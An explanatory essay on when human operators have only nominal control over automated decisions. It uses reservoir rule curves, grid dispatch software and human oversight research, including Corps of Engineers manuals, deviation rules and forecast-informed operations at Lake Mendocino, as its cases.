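# What reservoir rule curves and power dispatch algorithms teach about nominal human control

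## When a human operator is in control only in name

Dams and power grids ran on written rules and optimisation software long before modern AI, and people stayed at the controls throughout. As with AI systems today, this raises the question of whether those people can change what happens or only answer for it afterwards. Here, "operator" means the person on duty who carries out or approves an operating decision, not the dam owner or grid company behind them.

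A dam operator controls how much water leaves a reservoir, using gates, valves and turbines. At many dams, engineers made most of that decision years earlier. They drew a rule curve, a line that gives the target or maximum water level for each day of the year, and an official manual gives the release limits. On an ordinary day the operator reads the level, compares it with the curve, looks up the release and sets the gates. The operator needs judgement when something does not fit, such as a stuck gauge or a storm unlike any the engineers planned for.

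A grid dispatcher keeps electricity supply equal to demand from moment to moment. Every few minutes, software calculates the cheapest combination of power plant outputs that keeps the power lines within their limits. The dispatcher watches the results, the alarms and the state of the lines, talks to plants by telephone, and steps in when the calculation has missed something. A dispatcher who doubts a result may have only minutes to act before the next one arrives.

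### Nominal and effective control

Control is nominal when a person is formally responsible for a decision but could not in practice have changed it in response to a good reason. Control is effective when the person has the information, time, authority, means and freedom from penalty needed to make such a change. Both definitions refer to a good reason because almost any operator can change an outcome without controlling it, for example by pressing a button at random.

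Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, called nominal control "quasi-automation", in which a person rubber-stamps the output of an otherwise automatic system. One of his examples is a border police officer who receives a computer-generated lead about a passenger. European border guards have on average 12 seconds to assess a traveller, and Wagner thought an officer was highly unlikely to ignore such a lead, a view based partly on conversations with people who knew the system. Yet the officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while the software's developers are not. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the same defect in general terms, as oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so.

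Effective control has five conditions:

- Information: the operator can see enough of the situation, and understands the rule or software well enough, to recognise a bad decision.
- Time: the operator can reach a judgement and act on it before the decision takes effect.
- Authority: the operator may change the decision, without waiting for a permission that would come too late.
- Means: the operator has a working way to change it, such as a gate that moves on command or an override that actually alters the plant's instructions.
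- Freedom from penalty: an operator who departs from the rule for a good reason does not expect to suffer for it.

This reference uses these five as a working test, to ask the same questions about a flood, a blackout and an AI system. They have no legal standing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, also names four of them (usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome) and calls approval without them "largely formal". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the fifth as part of authority, which it says includes being able to override without harming one's career. Keeping the two separate is useful because a manual can grant an authority that managers punish people for using.

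The penalty need not be severe. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that having to file a report after each override may deter people who doubt they could explain themselves. Under their own test for effective oversight, the overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two conditions largely overlap with the five above. The last two concern the overseer's state of mind, while the five mostly concern the position in which an employer has put the overseer.

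Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the same applies here. Ten minutes is enough time to respond to a slow rise in a large reservoir, but not to a fault that spreads across a grid in seconds. Nobody has shown that a single threshold works everywhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the four-condition framework has no empirical validation as a universal test. The five conditions have none either.

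### Three sources of the test

The earliest work this section draws on is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits that opens by noting that electric power networks still need people. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

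An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skills that fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, but after a long spell of monitoring the same person may make it swing back and forth. The operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

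Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task" for the human operator. A plant owner installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator should judge by.

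The argument applies more strongly to the dispatcher than to the dam operator. Nobody can redo a least-cost calculation for a whole grid by hand in a few minutes. A dam operator can easily compare a water level with a line on a chart, but has difficulty knowing whether the line suits a particular storm. In both jobs, the necessary information includes knowledge that only practice maintains, as well as the data on a screen. Bainbridge also saw that software design can supply or remove the first two conditions. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

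The requirement that control respond to good reasons comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote about weapons that select their own targets, but they intended their account to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack information or options, or may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set out two necessary conditions for control.

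They call the first condition tracking, which requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on the pictures it received, because the wolves mostly stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so its accuracy on those pictures was little evidence of how it would perform when the background changed.

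The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. These two kinds of understanding can be split between people, so that no one has both. In one of the paper's cases, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. The same could happen at a dam if the engineers who wrote the manual expected operators to adapt it and the operators believed that it covered everything.

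Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can be under meaningful human control through its designers or legislators, even when the operator has little say. A well-made rule curve might therefore pass their test on a night when the person at the gates has no effective control. The five conditions are narrower because they apply only to a given person and a given decision, but that is what matters when somebody blames the operator. The wider concept is also unsettled. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports that writers now agree that "mere" control is not enough, while the meaning of "meaningful" remains vague and contested in law.

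*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people get blamed for the failures of systems they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error.

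Of the five conditions, the operators at Three Mile Island had the means to act, and used them, but lacked the information. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, is a less clear case. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Elish grants that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that they were badly placed to use it because they had long relied on automation, the warnings were confusing, and the controls hid each pilot's actions from the other. The autopilot had worked correctly under the certification rules, because it returned control to the pilots as specified.

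Elish limits the claim to public perceptions of fault, chiefly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. Elish also notes that some automated systems produce no crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. When an operator is blamed, that is a reason to apply the five conditions, but it does not show by itself that control was nominal, because operators with every opportunity to act well sometimes act badly.

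### Four places where a person can act

"Human control" can refer to different jobs. A person can approve a decision, override it, set the inputs that a rule or program uses to make it, or write the rule.

| Where the person acts | If the person does nothing | At a dam | On a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | The decision waits | An engineer signs off a gate movement before it happens | A dispatcher accepts a set of instructions before they go out |
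| Overriding | The decision goes ahead | An operator stops an automatic gate | A dispatcher blocks the instruction to one plant |
| Setting inputs | The calculation runs on the existing figures | An operator corrects a faulty level reading | A dispatcher adds megawatts to the demand forecast |
| Writing the rule | The old rule stays in force | Engineers redraw the rule curve | The grid company changes the limits in the software |

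The distinction used here between approving and overriding comes from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares an approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. Older scales of automation put the two at adjacent levels. At one level the computer acts if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux consider the two different in kind, because silence stops the process in the first case and lets it run in the second. When time is short, an overloaded approver therefore holds everything up or starts approving without reading, while an overloaded overrider misses the chance to object.

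Baum and Laux have another category for people who set limits in advance and revise them with experience. It covers some of the work of setting inputs and much of the work of writing rules, but the two should be separated for operators, because a dispatcher on shift can often adjust a forecast but can seldom rewrite the program. An operator's influence through inputs is also easy to overlook. If a dispatcher distrusts the demand forecast, raises it, and then accepts every instruction the software produces from the new figure, the approval log will show complete agreement with the software, even though the dispatcher influenced those instructions.

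### Two operators with the same record

Suppose Ruth and Tom work in similar control rooms. Over a year, each receives 1,000 recommendations from the software and accepts them all, and every one happens to be sound. Ruth has effective control because she compares each recommendation with readings she understands and would have refused a bad one. Tom sees only a number and an accept button, and to refuse, he would have to telephone a manager who has never backed a refusal. He would have accepted anything, so his control is nominal, even though his record is identical to Ruth's.

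A little algebra shows why. Let *b* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *g* the probability that an operator accepts a sound one, and *d* the probability that the operator accepts a bad one. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *d*

Ruth and Tom differ only in *d*, which is 0 for her and 1 for him. When *b* is zero, *d* drops out of the sum, so their acceptance rates are the same. If one recommendation in the thousand had been bad, Ruth would have accepted 999 and Tom 1,000, and an auditor could easily mistake her single refusal for a slip. An auditor therefore cannot tell nominal from effective control by the acceptance rate alone.

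Baum and Laux reach the same point from the theory of causation. When a process runs by default, its output is the same whether the operator watches it closely or leaves it alone. Watching changes what would have happened if an output had been defective. Ruth's control consists in what would have happened in such a case, which a log of actual events does not record.

This is a reason to doubt one of Wagner's seven criteria for quasi-automation. Most of them resemble the five conditions, but under the last, an operator who only very rarely disagrees with the machine very probably has too little agency. That is a fair suspicion when the machine often errs. When it is nearly always right, Ruth would be judged to have too little agency, and a manager who tried to satisfy the criterion would be asking her to reject sound recommendations. A high override rate is also weak evidence of real control,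 since people sometimes override correct outputs out of misplaced confidence or, as Sterz and colleagues note, to feel needed.

Suppose Tom has Ruth's screen and a manager who backs refusals, but after a few quiet months he stops looking. He would accept anything, yet he still meets all five conditions, because they test only whether he could have acted. Sterz and colleagues would find his oversight ineffective because he lacks either self-control or fitting intentions, and how much he is to blame depends on which he lacks. If the job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention, they count that as a loss of self-control, which is one of their requirements for moral responsibility. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance suggests that this excuse will often be valid.

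*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put people in a position close to Ruth and Tom's. Thirty-six participants completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the researchers had planted a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects. In 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success. Heart measurements, breathing measurements and typing rate did not distinguish the two outcomes. Time did to some extent, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

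Planting errors in the code made it possible to see who would catch them, which ordinary tasks with correct code could not have shown. The participants were mostly programmers of middling skill in a laboratory, so the 39 per cent success rate cannot be applied to dam operators or dispatchers. The method is more transferable, though not to live equipment. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A false reading at a real spillway could also do harm. A simulator avoids that harm and can show whether operators recognise a bad recommendation, but it is a poor guide to whether they would dare to refuse one on shift, with a manager on the telephone.

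## How rule curves decide what a reservoir releases

A reservoir needs empty space to reduce a flood and stored water to supply a town through a drought. Many dams use the same volume for both purposes, so water that the dam owner keeps for the summer takes up space that a winter flood might need. A rule curve sets the balance between these two uses in advance for each day of the year.

### From storage calculations to water control manuals

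In 1883 the engineer W. Rippl published an early method for calculating how much storage a reservoir needs to meet a steady demand. It dealt only with supply. For each dry spell in the record of the river's flow, an engineer adds up how much demand exceeded inflow. The largest total is the storage needed. If a town uses 3 units of water a month and the river brings only 1 unit a month for half a year, the reservoir must hold 12 units when the dry spell begins.

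The calculation for floods is almost the reverse. The engineer chooses a large flood for the dam to control and adds up the inflow beyond the largest release the river downstream can safely carry. The reservoir must have that much empty space before the flood arrives.

water to store = total of (demand − inflow) over the worst dry spell

space to keep empty = total of (inflow − safe release) over the chosen flood

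Where floods and droughts come in different seasons, the same reservoir space can be kept empty to catch floods in one season and filled to store water for the other. At most dams in its Portland District, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs civil dams, must keep water levels low whenever possible from 1 December to 31 January, the wet months. It can refill the reservoirs as the flood season passes. One of the Corps's planning pamphlets, *EP 1110-2-9*, describes how to draw a seasonal curve. Engineers set trial operating rules, including an assumption about how much the operator will know of the coming inflow. They then use a spreadsheet or a computer model to calculate how past or hypothetical floods would pass through the reservoir, and plot the storage needed against the date.

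Congress gave such rules legal force at many American dams in the Flood Control Act of 1944. Section 7, which FindLaw reproduces, required the Secretary of War to prescribe how dam owners use flood control and navigation storage at reservoirs built at least partly with federal money for those purposes. It largely exempted the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and flood control agency. The Army Corps of Engineers now writes these regulations, including for dams it does not own. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Army Corps of Engineers* (2016), the Corps ran its own 707 dams and was responsible for flood control operations at another 134.

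All of these dams operate under water control manuals. A manual covers one dam or a whole river system and contains the rule curve, the release limits, the local flood history and the data collection arrangements. The *Missouri River Mainstem Reservoir System Master Water Control Manual* (2018) has seven volumes, one for the system and one for each of its six dams.

### Zones, curves and release limits

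Engineers divide a reservoir into horizontal zones, which the Corps calls pools. The inactive pool at the bottom collects sediment. Above it, the conservation pool holds water for uses such as hydropower, town supply, navigation and wildlife. The flood pool at the top stays empty between floods. The rule curve marks the boundary between the conservation pool and the flood pool on a given date.

That boundary doesn't have to move. *Water control management*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists three arrangements for flood storage at non-Corps dams. The allocation can stay the same all year, follow a fixed seasonal pattern, or vary from year to year with a measurement such as snow cover. The last arrangement adapts to conditions, but by a formula that engineers wrote beforehand.

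A rule curve sets the level the reservoir should have, and separate release limits set how quickly the operator may bring it there. At Alamo Dam in Arizona, the schedule for use when communications fail limits how fast the operator may increase the release. Below 500 cubic feet per second, the release may rise by 250 in an hour, and the permitted increase grows in steps to 2,000 an hour once the flow passes 3,000. Going from nothing to 7,000 cubic feet per second (about 200 cubic metres per second) therefore takes at least seven hours. The dam's instructions list the flooding of streambed crossings downstream as a major constraint, and a gradual increase gives people there some time to get out of the way.

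### A worked example

An imaginary reservoir holds 80 units of water when full and can safely release at most 5 units a day. It must be able to control a winter storm that brings 15 units a day for two days. It therefore needs 2 × (15 − 5) = 20 units of empty space in winter, which limits storage to 60 units.

One winter morning the reservoir holds 68 units and the river brings in 1 unit a day. The rule requires the operator to release 5 units a day, or less if that is enough to bring storage down to 60.

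| Day | Storage at start | Inflow | Release | Storage at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 1 | 5 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

The release starts at once, and the 8 excess units are gone in two days. The calculation does not use the weather forecast. If the storm arrives on the third day, the reservoir rises from 60 to 80 and just contains it. If the operator had released only the inflow and kept the reservoir at 68, the same storm would have brought 8 units more than it could hold. But if the rest of the season is dry, the dam owner has lost 8 units of water without any benefit.

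The choice between these risks depends on the odds. Let *p* be the chance that the storm comes, *c* the damage from each unit that the reservoir cannot hold, and *v* the value of each unit of stored water in a dry season. Releasing the excess is the better bet when

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *v*

If an uncontrolled unit of water does 19 times as much damage as a stored unit is worth, releasing is better whenever *p*, the chance of the storm, is above 5 per cent. A fixed curve amounts to an estimate of *p* for each date, made when the engineers drew the curve. That estimate can be good for an average winter but poor for a particular week or year. Two specialists told GAO that many of the Corps's curves assume an extreme event is equally likely in any year, which may not be true.

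### Who decides the release

The word "operator" can cover two jobs at a dam. The gate operator, whom the Corps often calls a dam tender, works at the dam and moves the gates. Water managers, often in an office in a distant city, decide how much to release.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Standing Instructions to the Project Operator for Water Control* (2002) for Alamo Dam strictly separate the job of deciding releases from the job of operating the gates. The gate operator takes orders from a Reservoir Operations Center and "may not independently implement any gate change", even one with no effect on the operation of the reservoir. Moving a gate for maintenance also needs advance approval. On the organisation chart, the water managers belong to the engineering division and the dam tender to the construction and operations division, and the two chains of command meet only at the District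 Engineer, who heads the Los Angeles office.

If the gate operator loses contact with the centre, the operator follows the last instructions for 24 hours, then a printed chart that gives the release for each water level. The operator must stay at the dam unless in personal danger, which is presumed once the water rises above 1,259.6 feet. The operator has real discretion only when communications have failed or an emergency, such as an equipment failure, demands immediate action. The operator may then act independently and report it as soon as possible.

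At Seven Oaks Dam in California, San Bernardino County's flood control district works the gates, while a storm centre in Orange County decides the releases. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Standing Instructions to the Project Operators (Dam Tender) for Water Control* (2003) requires gate operators who lose contact while the water is rising to leave the gates as they are, unless an emergency makes a change necessary. Once the level has fallen for eight hours in a row, they set the gates from a table. With the water between 2,298 and 2,325 feet, for example, they open the three gates to 2.2, 2.8 and 2.2 feet, which releases about 2,500 cubic feet per second.

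These gate operators mostly lack authority, one of the five conditions for effective control. Their control over the release is nominal only if somebody holds them responsible for it, and the instructions make them responsible only for the equipment, the readings and carrying out orders. They have considerable control over the readings. If silt has jammed a gauge, the operator must report the fault instead of the false number. At Seven Oaks, silt or debris can also make the water look deeper than it is, in which case the operator must describe the problem and estimate the true depth. A water manager many miles away may have no other way to learn that a reading is wrong, so operators can change the release by correcting the reading, even though they have no say over the release itself.

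The water managers have more information and more authority, but they too work within the plan. At Alamo Dam, any non-emergency departure from the plan needs advance approval from the Division Engineer, a level above the Los Angeles office. If storage is 68 units and the limit is 60, a water manager needs that approval to keep the extra 8.

### Why agencies and operators like fixed rules

Fixed rules let people settle disputes over a reservoir's releases before the water rises. Mower and Miranda (2013), in *Frameworks for amending reservoir water management*, describe rule curves as an attempt to balance needs such as flood control, irrigation, and fish and wildlife. Farmers, towns and power companies can argue about that balance for years while engineers draft the curve. Without a curve, a water manager would have to choose between these groups during a storm and would be personally responsible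 for the choice.

Rules also save time, and operators can use them when the people who wrote them are unavailable. For dams outside the Corps, the federal regulation calls for rules that the owner can apply, as far as practicable, without calling a Corps representative to interpret them during operations. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages much of the West's water supply, requires each dam's written procedures to include every instruction needed to operate it safely. A new employee on a night shift can follow such procedures but may not know when they no longer fit the conditions.

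Another attraction of rule curves is that operators can prove compliance afterwards, since anyone can compare the log of levels and releases with the schedule. After the Missouri River flood of 2011, which brought the highest runoff since 1898 and record releases, GAO asked experts to review what the Corps had done. GAO's *Missouri River Flood and Drought* notes that the Corps bases its release decisions on the river's master manual, and the experts agreed that the Corps had acted appropriately in the circumstances. Wivenhoe Dam's manual also became central to the litigation over the dam after the 2011 Brisbane flood.

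When a dam owner outside the Corps appears to depart from the rules without approval, the Corps first raises the matter with the owner. If the owner does not promptly correct the departure, the regulation calls for written notice "as a matter of record", and the Corps can then involve its lawyers.

This makes departing from the curve personally riskier for the manager than following it. If the water manager in the example releases 8 units and a drought follows, the manager can point to the curve. A manager who keeps the 8 units without approval and then faces the storm has no such defence, even if the chance of the storm was tiny and keeping the water was the better choice at the time. Of the five conditions, freedom from penalty is the one a fixed rule most easily weakens, because the rule protects only the people who follow it.

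The same considerations help explain why operators have often preferred rule curves to optimisation models. An optimisation model is a program that searches for the series of releases with the greatest total benefit, given predicted inflows and a value for each use of the water. Researchers have been developing such models for reservoirs over several decades. In principle they can outperform a fixed curve, because they can use this week's conditions as well as the season's average.

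However, a water manager cannot easily check such a model's answer, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The model also needs explicit numbers for quantities such as *c* and *v* in the example, so its users must state how much flood damage they would risk for a given amount of water. A curve includes a similar trade-off without stating it. And because the model's answer changes with each new prediction, if a flood occurred after a manager followed it, the manager would have to defend the prediction, the values and the program instead of a line on a chart. Four of the five specialists GAO interviewed saw a related reluctance at the Corps. They said its primary mission of flood control makes the uncertainty of forecasts hard to accept.

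These arguments support rules that people can check and defend, but they don't show that curves produce better releases. An agency may reasonably accept losing some water in exchange for such rules. The loss grows as a curve ages, and the ease of proving compliance gives people no reason to notice it.

### How closely practice follows the curve

Until recently the Corps could not have said how often its reservoirs met their targets. Its districts kept their own records in their own formats. Patterson, Doyle and Kuzma (2018) found in *Creating Data as a Service for U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Reservoirs* that only 51 per cent of the districts provided historic reservoir data online. The researchers assembled a national database of daily readings and operational targets, which are the management goals for the water level over time. The database runs to September 2015, and the Corps has not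 vetted it.

Patterson and Doyle (2018), in *A Nationwide Analysis of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Reservoir Performance*, used these data to compare actual levels with targets at 233 reservoirs, measuring the timing, frequency, duration and size of departures. They found that 56 per cent of the reservoirs consistently met their targets, 30 per cent were borderline, and 13 per cent had frequent and large departures.

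Water levels cannot show whether the 56 per cent reflects obedience or the 13 per cent reflects operators using their judgement. Suppose three reservoirs stand at 68 on a day when the curve gives 60. At the first, a storm has just passed and the operator is releasing 5 units a day, as the rule requires. At the second, the staff stopped using the curve years ago because it no longer fits the reservoir. At the third, a water manager has looked at a dry forecast and decided to keep the water. All three are equally far above target, but only at the third has someone made a fresh decision to depart from the rule.

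Levels below the target are often easier to explain, because operators cannot raise a reservoir without enough inflow. Among the reservoirs with large departures, Patterson and Doyle attributed 52 per cent of cases to shortages, all of them in the Corps's South Pacific and Southwestern divisions. The large departures at the other reservoirs, about 15 of them, had some other explanation.

The age of a reservoir's design does not by itself show whether its rule curve has gone wrong, or in which direction, though it is a plausible warning sign. Of the Corps's reservoirs, 89 per cent date from before 1980, and Patterson, Tchamkina and Doyle (2019), in *Managing rivers under changing environmental and societal boundary conditions, Part 2*, point out that many of the expectations behind their design assumed the future would resemble the past. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke University policy institute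 that produced this research, gives examples from nine reservoirs whose design documents the team obtained. Sediment was building up at twice the expected rate at the Redmond reservoir in Kansas, but 15 per cent more slowly than expected at Philpott.

### Manuals without a documented review

The Corps's regulation called for reviewing each manual at least every ten years. When GAO interviewed officials from 15 of the 38 districts for its 2016 audit, all 15 said they did not document their informal reviews, which they regarded as part of the daily routine. The Corps had no guidance on what counted as a review. In one district, no current employee had worked on a certain manual, and the staff did not know why their predecessors had written it as they had. Only one of the eight regional divisions tracked whether the plans in its manuals matched what the dams did.

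Officials in one district told GAO that they had asked for money to revise several outdated manuals but had not received it. They ran those dams differently from the approved plans without requesting deviations, and relied on handwritten notes and what experienced staff remembered. Sediment had built up in one of the reservoirs, and the district was operating it 22 feet (nearly 7 metres) above the level in the approved plan.

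Money explains part of the neglect. Most district officials said revisions often ranked below equipment and levee repairs. One district spent about $100,000 on revising a single section of a plan, while another needed more than $10 million and over 25 years for a manual covering several dams, mainly because of lawsuits. According to slides from CW3E, a weather and water research centre in California, even an uncontested revision can involve new flood statistics, computer modelling of alternatives, public workshops, an environmental study and several rounds of review. The negotiation that goes into a rule makes it useful in a dispute, but also makes it expensive to reopen, so the rule stays in force after conditions have changed.

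The Corps has since changed its procedures. In 2017 it replaced its 1987 general manual with a new one, *Management of Water Control Systems*. In November 2018 it published guidance on what a review involves and how to document it, and set up a central database that records when each manual was last reviewed and revised and whether it needs another revision. GAO then closed both of its recommendations as implemented. These steps let headquarters see which manuals are out of date. They do not fund the revisions, and a manual with a recent review date may still need revision.

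The reservoir 22 feet above its plan is hard to classify as a case of judgement or of an outdated rule, because it involved both. Somebody in the district noticed that the plan no longer suited the reservoir and changed the operation, apparently for a good reason. The new level then became routine, and later staff could follow it with as little thought as they would have given the old one. In December 2014, by contrast, the Corps approved a deviation at a California dam so that the district could keep storm water during a drought. The evidence of judgement is much better there, because that particular decision had a stated reason and an approval.

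The undocumented change also removed the main advantage of a fixed rule. If a flood had followed, the district could not have shown that it complied with the approved plan or that anyone had authorised the departure. If the dam's printed emergency schedule came from the same old plan, a gate operator who lost contact with the office would have had to use water levels that the office no longer used.

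## Who may depart from a rule curve, and when

A dam owner or water manager who wants to run a reservoir differently from its manual normally has to request a deviation first. In an emergency, people at the dam can act first and explain afterwards. Whether either route gives anyone effective control depends largely on how long permission takes compared with how fast the water rises.

### The deviation procedure

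The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure for departing from a rule curve at dams that the Corps regulates but does not own. The Chief of Engineers, who commands the Corps, can delegate the approvals.

| Situation | Who decides | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger to the dam, or another serious hazard | The dam owner, alone | A report at once by the fastest means available, and a written justification the same day |
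| An emergency departure that needs to continue | The Chief of Engineers or a delegate | Express approval |
| Any other departure | The Chief of Engineers or a delegate | Approval in advance |
| A prolonged departure | The Chief of Engineers or a delegate | A joint study with the owner, to make sure it would not unduly compromise the plan as a whole |
| An emergency in which the Corps wants to change the plan | The Corps | Written confirmation to the owner the same day, with reasons |

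The owner's emergency power covers only short departures, so a manager could hardly use it to save water for a dry summer that is still months away. For the Corps's own reservoirs, eCFR's *Water control management (ER 1110-2-240)* requires every manual to include a section on emergencies, including droughts, so a manager who follows that section in a drought is still following the manual.

The code gives the emergency power to the dam owner, so the operator on duty has it only if the owner has delegated it, as the Corps has at Alamo Dam. The code also requires each manual to include special instructions for the dam tender to follow when communications fail, such as the printed schedules at Alamo and Seven Oaks. An operator who loses contact must therefore carry out the plan alone, but gains little freedom to change it.

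Until recently the Corps left little room for weather forecasts in these decisions. In May 2016 it added a sentence to its water management regulation that lets managers use forecasts to plan future operations, but requires them to base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". Talbot and Yeates (2026), who work on the Corps's forecasting programme, quote this sentence in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* and present it as the policy change that allows the Corps to use forecasts. Even so, a manager who wants to keep water above the curve because the forecast is dry still needs a deviation, or a manual that already allows for the forecast.

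### Why the rule failed at Lake Mendocino

Coyote Valley Dam, which the Corps completed in 1959, forms Lake Mendocino in northern California. About 650,000 people drink water from the lake. From November to February, the lake's rule curve limited storage to 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). From March, the limit rose by 600 acre-feet a day until it reached 111,000.

In December 2012 Lake Mendocino stood above its winter limit, and the Corps released water as the rule required. A drought followed, and in each of the next three years the local water agency had to ask state regulators to relax the minimum flows in the river below the dam, because maintaining them risked draining the lake. Nick Malasavage, who runs operations for the Corps's San Francisco District, said in Sonoma Water's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and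 Lake Mendocino* (2025) that the old manual required the Corps to make room for the next storm regardless of the coming weather.

The drought exposed an earlier loss of water supply. Much of the lake's water came from a neighbouring river, the Eel, through a hydropower project. In 2004 federal regulators changed the power company's licence, and the company began operating under the new terms in 2006. The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Water Year (WY) 2020 Deviation Request, Lake Mendocino* (2019) reports that the transfer averaged about 150,000 acre-feet a year up to 2006, and that the change reduced it to about 65,000 from 2007 to 2017. The amount transferred between March and the start of June fell from about 40,000 acre-feet to slightly less than 15,000.

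The spring figures matter most because the curve scheduled refilling for spring. The storage limit rose by 42,600 acre-feet between March and mid-May, and the old spring transfer brought in nearly that much. The new transfer brought in about a third of that amount, which left the lake dependent on late spring storms. The Corps had revised the manual in 1986 and 2011 without changing the flood control schedule, so water managers still had to release water in winter that they could no longer count on replacing.

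### How much warning a manager needs

Under forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO), managers use weather and river forecasts to decide whether to keep or release water. They hold some water above the curve while the forecast is dry and release it when a storm is on the way. This works only if the warning comes early enough for them to get the water out.

The imaginary reservoir from the previous section shows why. It can hold 80 units, has a winter limit of 60 and can safely release 5 a day. It again stands at 68 with 1 unit a day flowing in, but this time the manager keeps the extra 8 until forecasters predict a storm. Clearing the excess takes two days because the level falls by a net 4 units a day, and the storm then adds 20 units.

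| Warning before the storm | Storage when the storm arrives | Water the reservoir cannot hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 8 |
| 1 day | 64 | 4 |
| 2 days | 60 | 0 |
| 3 days | 60 | 0 |

In general, holding the excess is safe only when

warning time ≥ excess ÷ (safe release − inflow) + time taken to decide

Both terms on the right can grow at a bad moment. If earlier rain has raised the inflow to 3 units a day, the reservoir falls by only 2 a day and the manager needs four days' warning, or five if permission takes a day. A slow approval procedure therefore reduces how much water the manager can safely hold. With three days' warning and an inflow of 1, the manager can hold at most 3 × 4 = 12 units above the curve if the decision is immediate, but only 8 if approval takes a day.

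Forecasters also miss storms. Keep *p* for the chance of the storm, *c* for the damage per uncontrolled unit and *v* for the value of a stored one, and let *m* be the share of storms that arrive with too little warning. Leaving false alarms aside, holding is the better bet when

*p* × *m* × *c* < (1 − *p*) × *v*

Suppose *c* is 19 times *v*, as before, and the chance of a storm is 20 per cent. Without a forecast, the manager should release the water, because 20 per cent is well above the 5 per cent break-even point. With a forecast, holding the water is better as long as *m* is below about 21 per cent, so forecasters must give enough warning of roughly four storms in five. False alarms raise that requirement, because they lead the manager to release water for storms that never come.

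### From virtual trials to a new manual

A steering committee formed in 2014 to find out whether forecasts were good enough to guide operations at Lake Mendocino. Its members came from the local water agency, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and state and federal agencies including the Corps. The Corps's own modelling centre, a weather centre at Scripps and the water agency each carried out a study, and all three concluded that using forecasts could recover some of the lost water without weakening flood protection.

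The water agency also ran a virtual trial from December 2016 to June 2017. Each day a computer model calculated a recommended release from a range of river forecasts, the lake's current storage and conditions downstream. The agency applied these releases to a simulated lake while the Corps operated the real one. The winter was very wet. The simulated lake peaked lower than the real lake at the height of the flood season, yet finished in May with about 5,000 acre-feet more. Total releases were similar but came at different times. Flooding downstream was no worse in the simulation, though the committee pointed out that the trial covered only one season.

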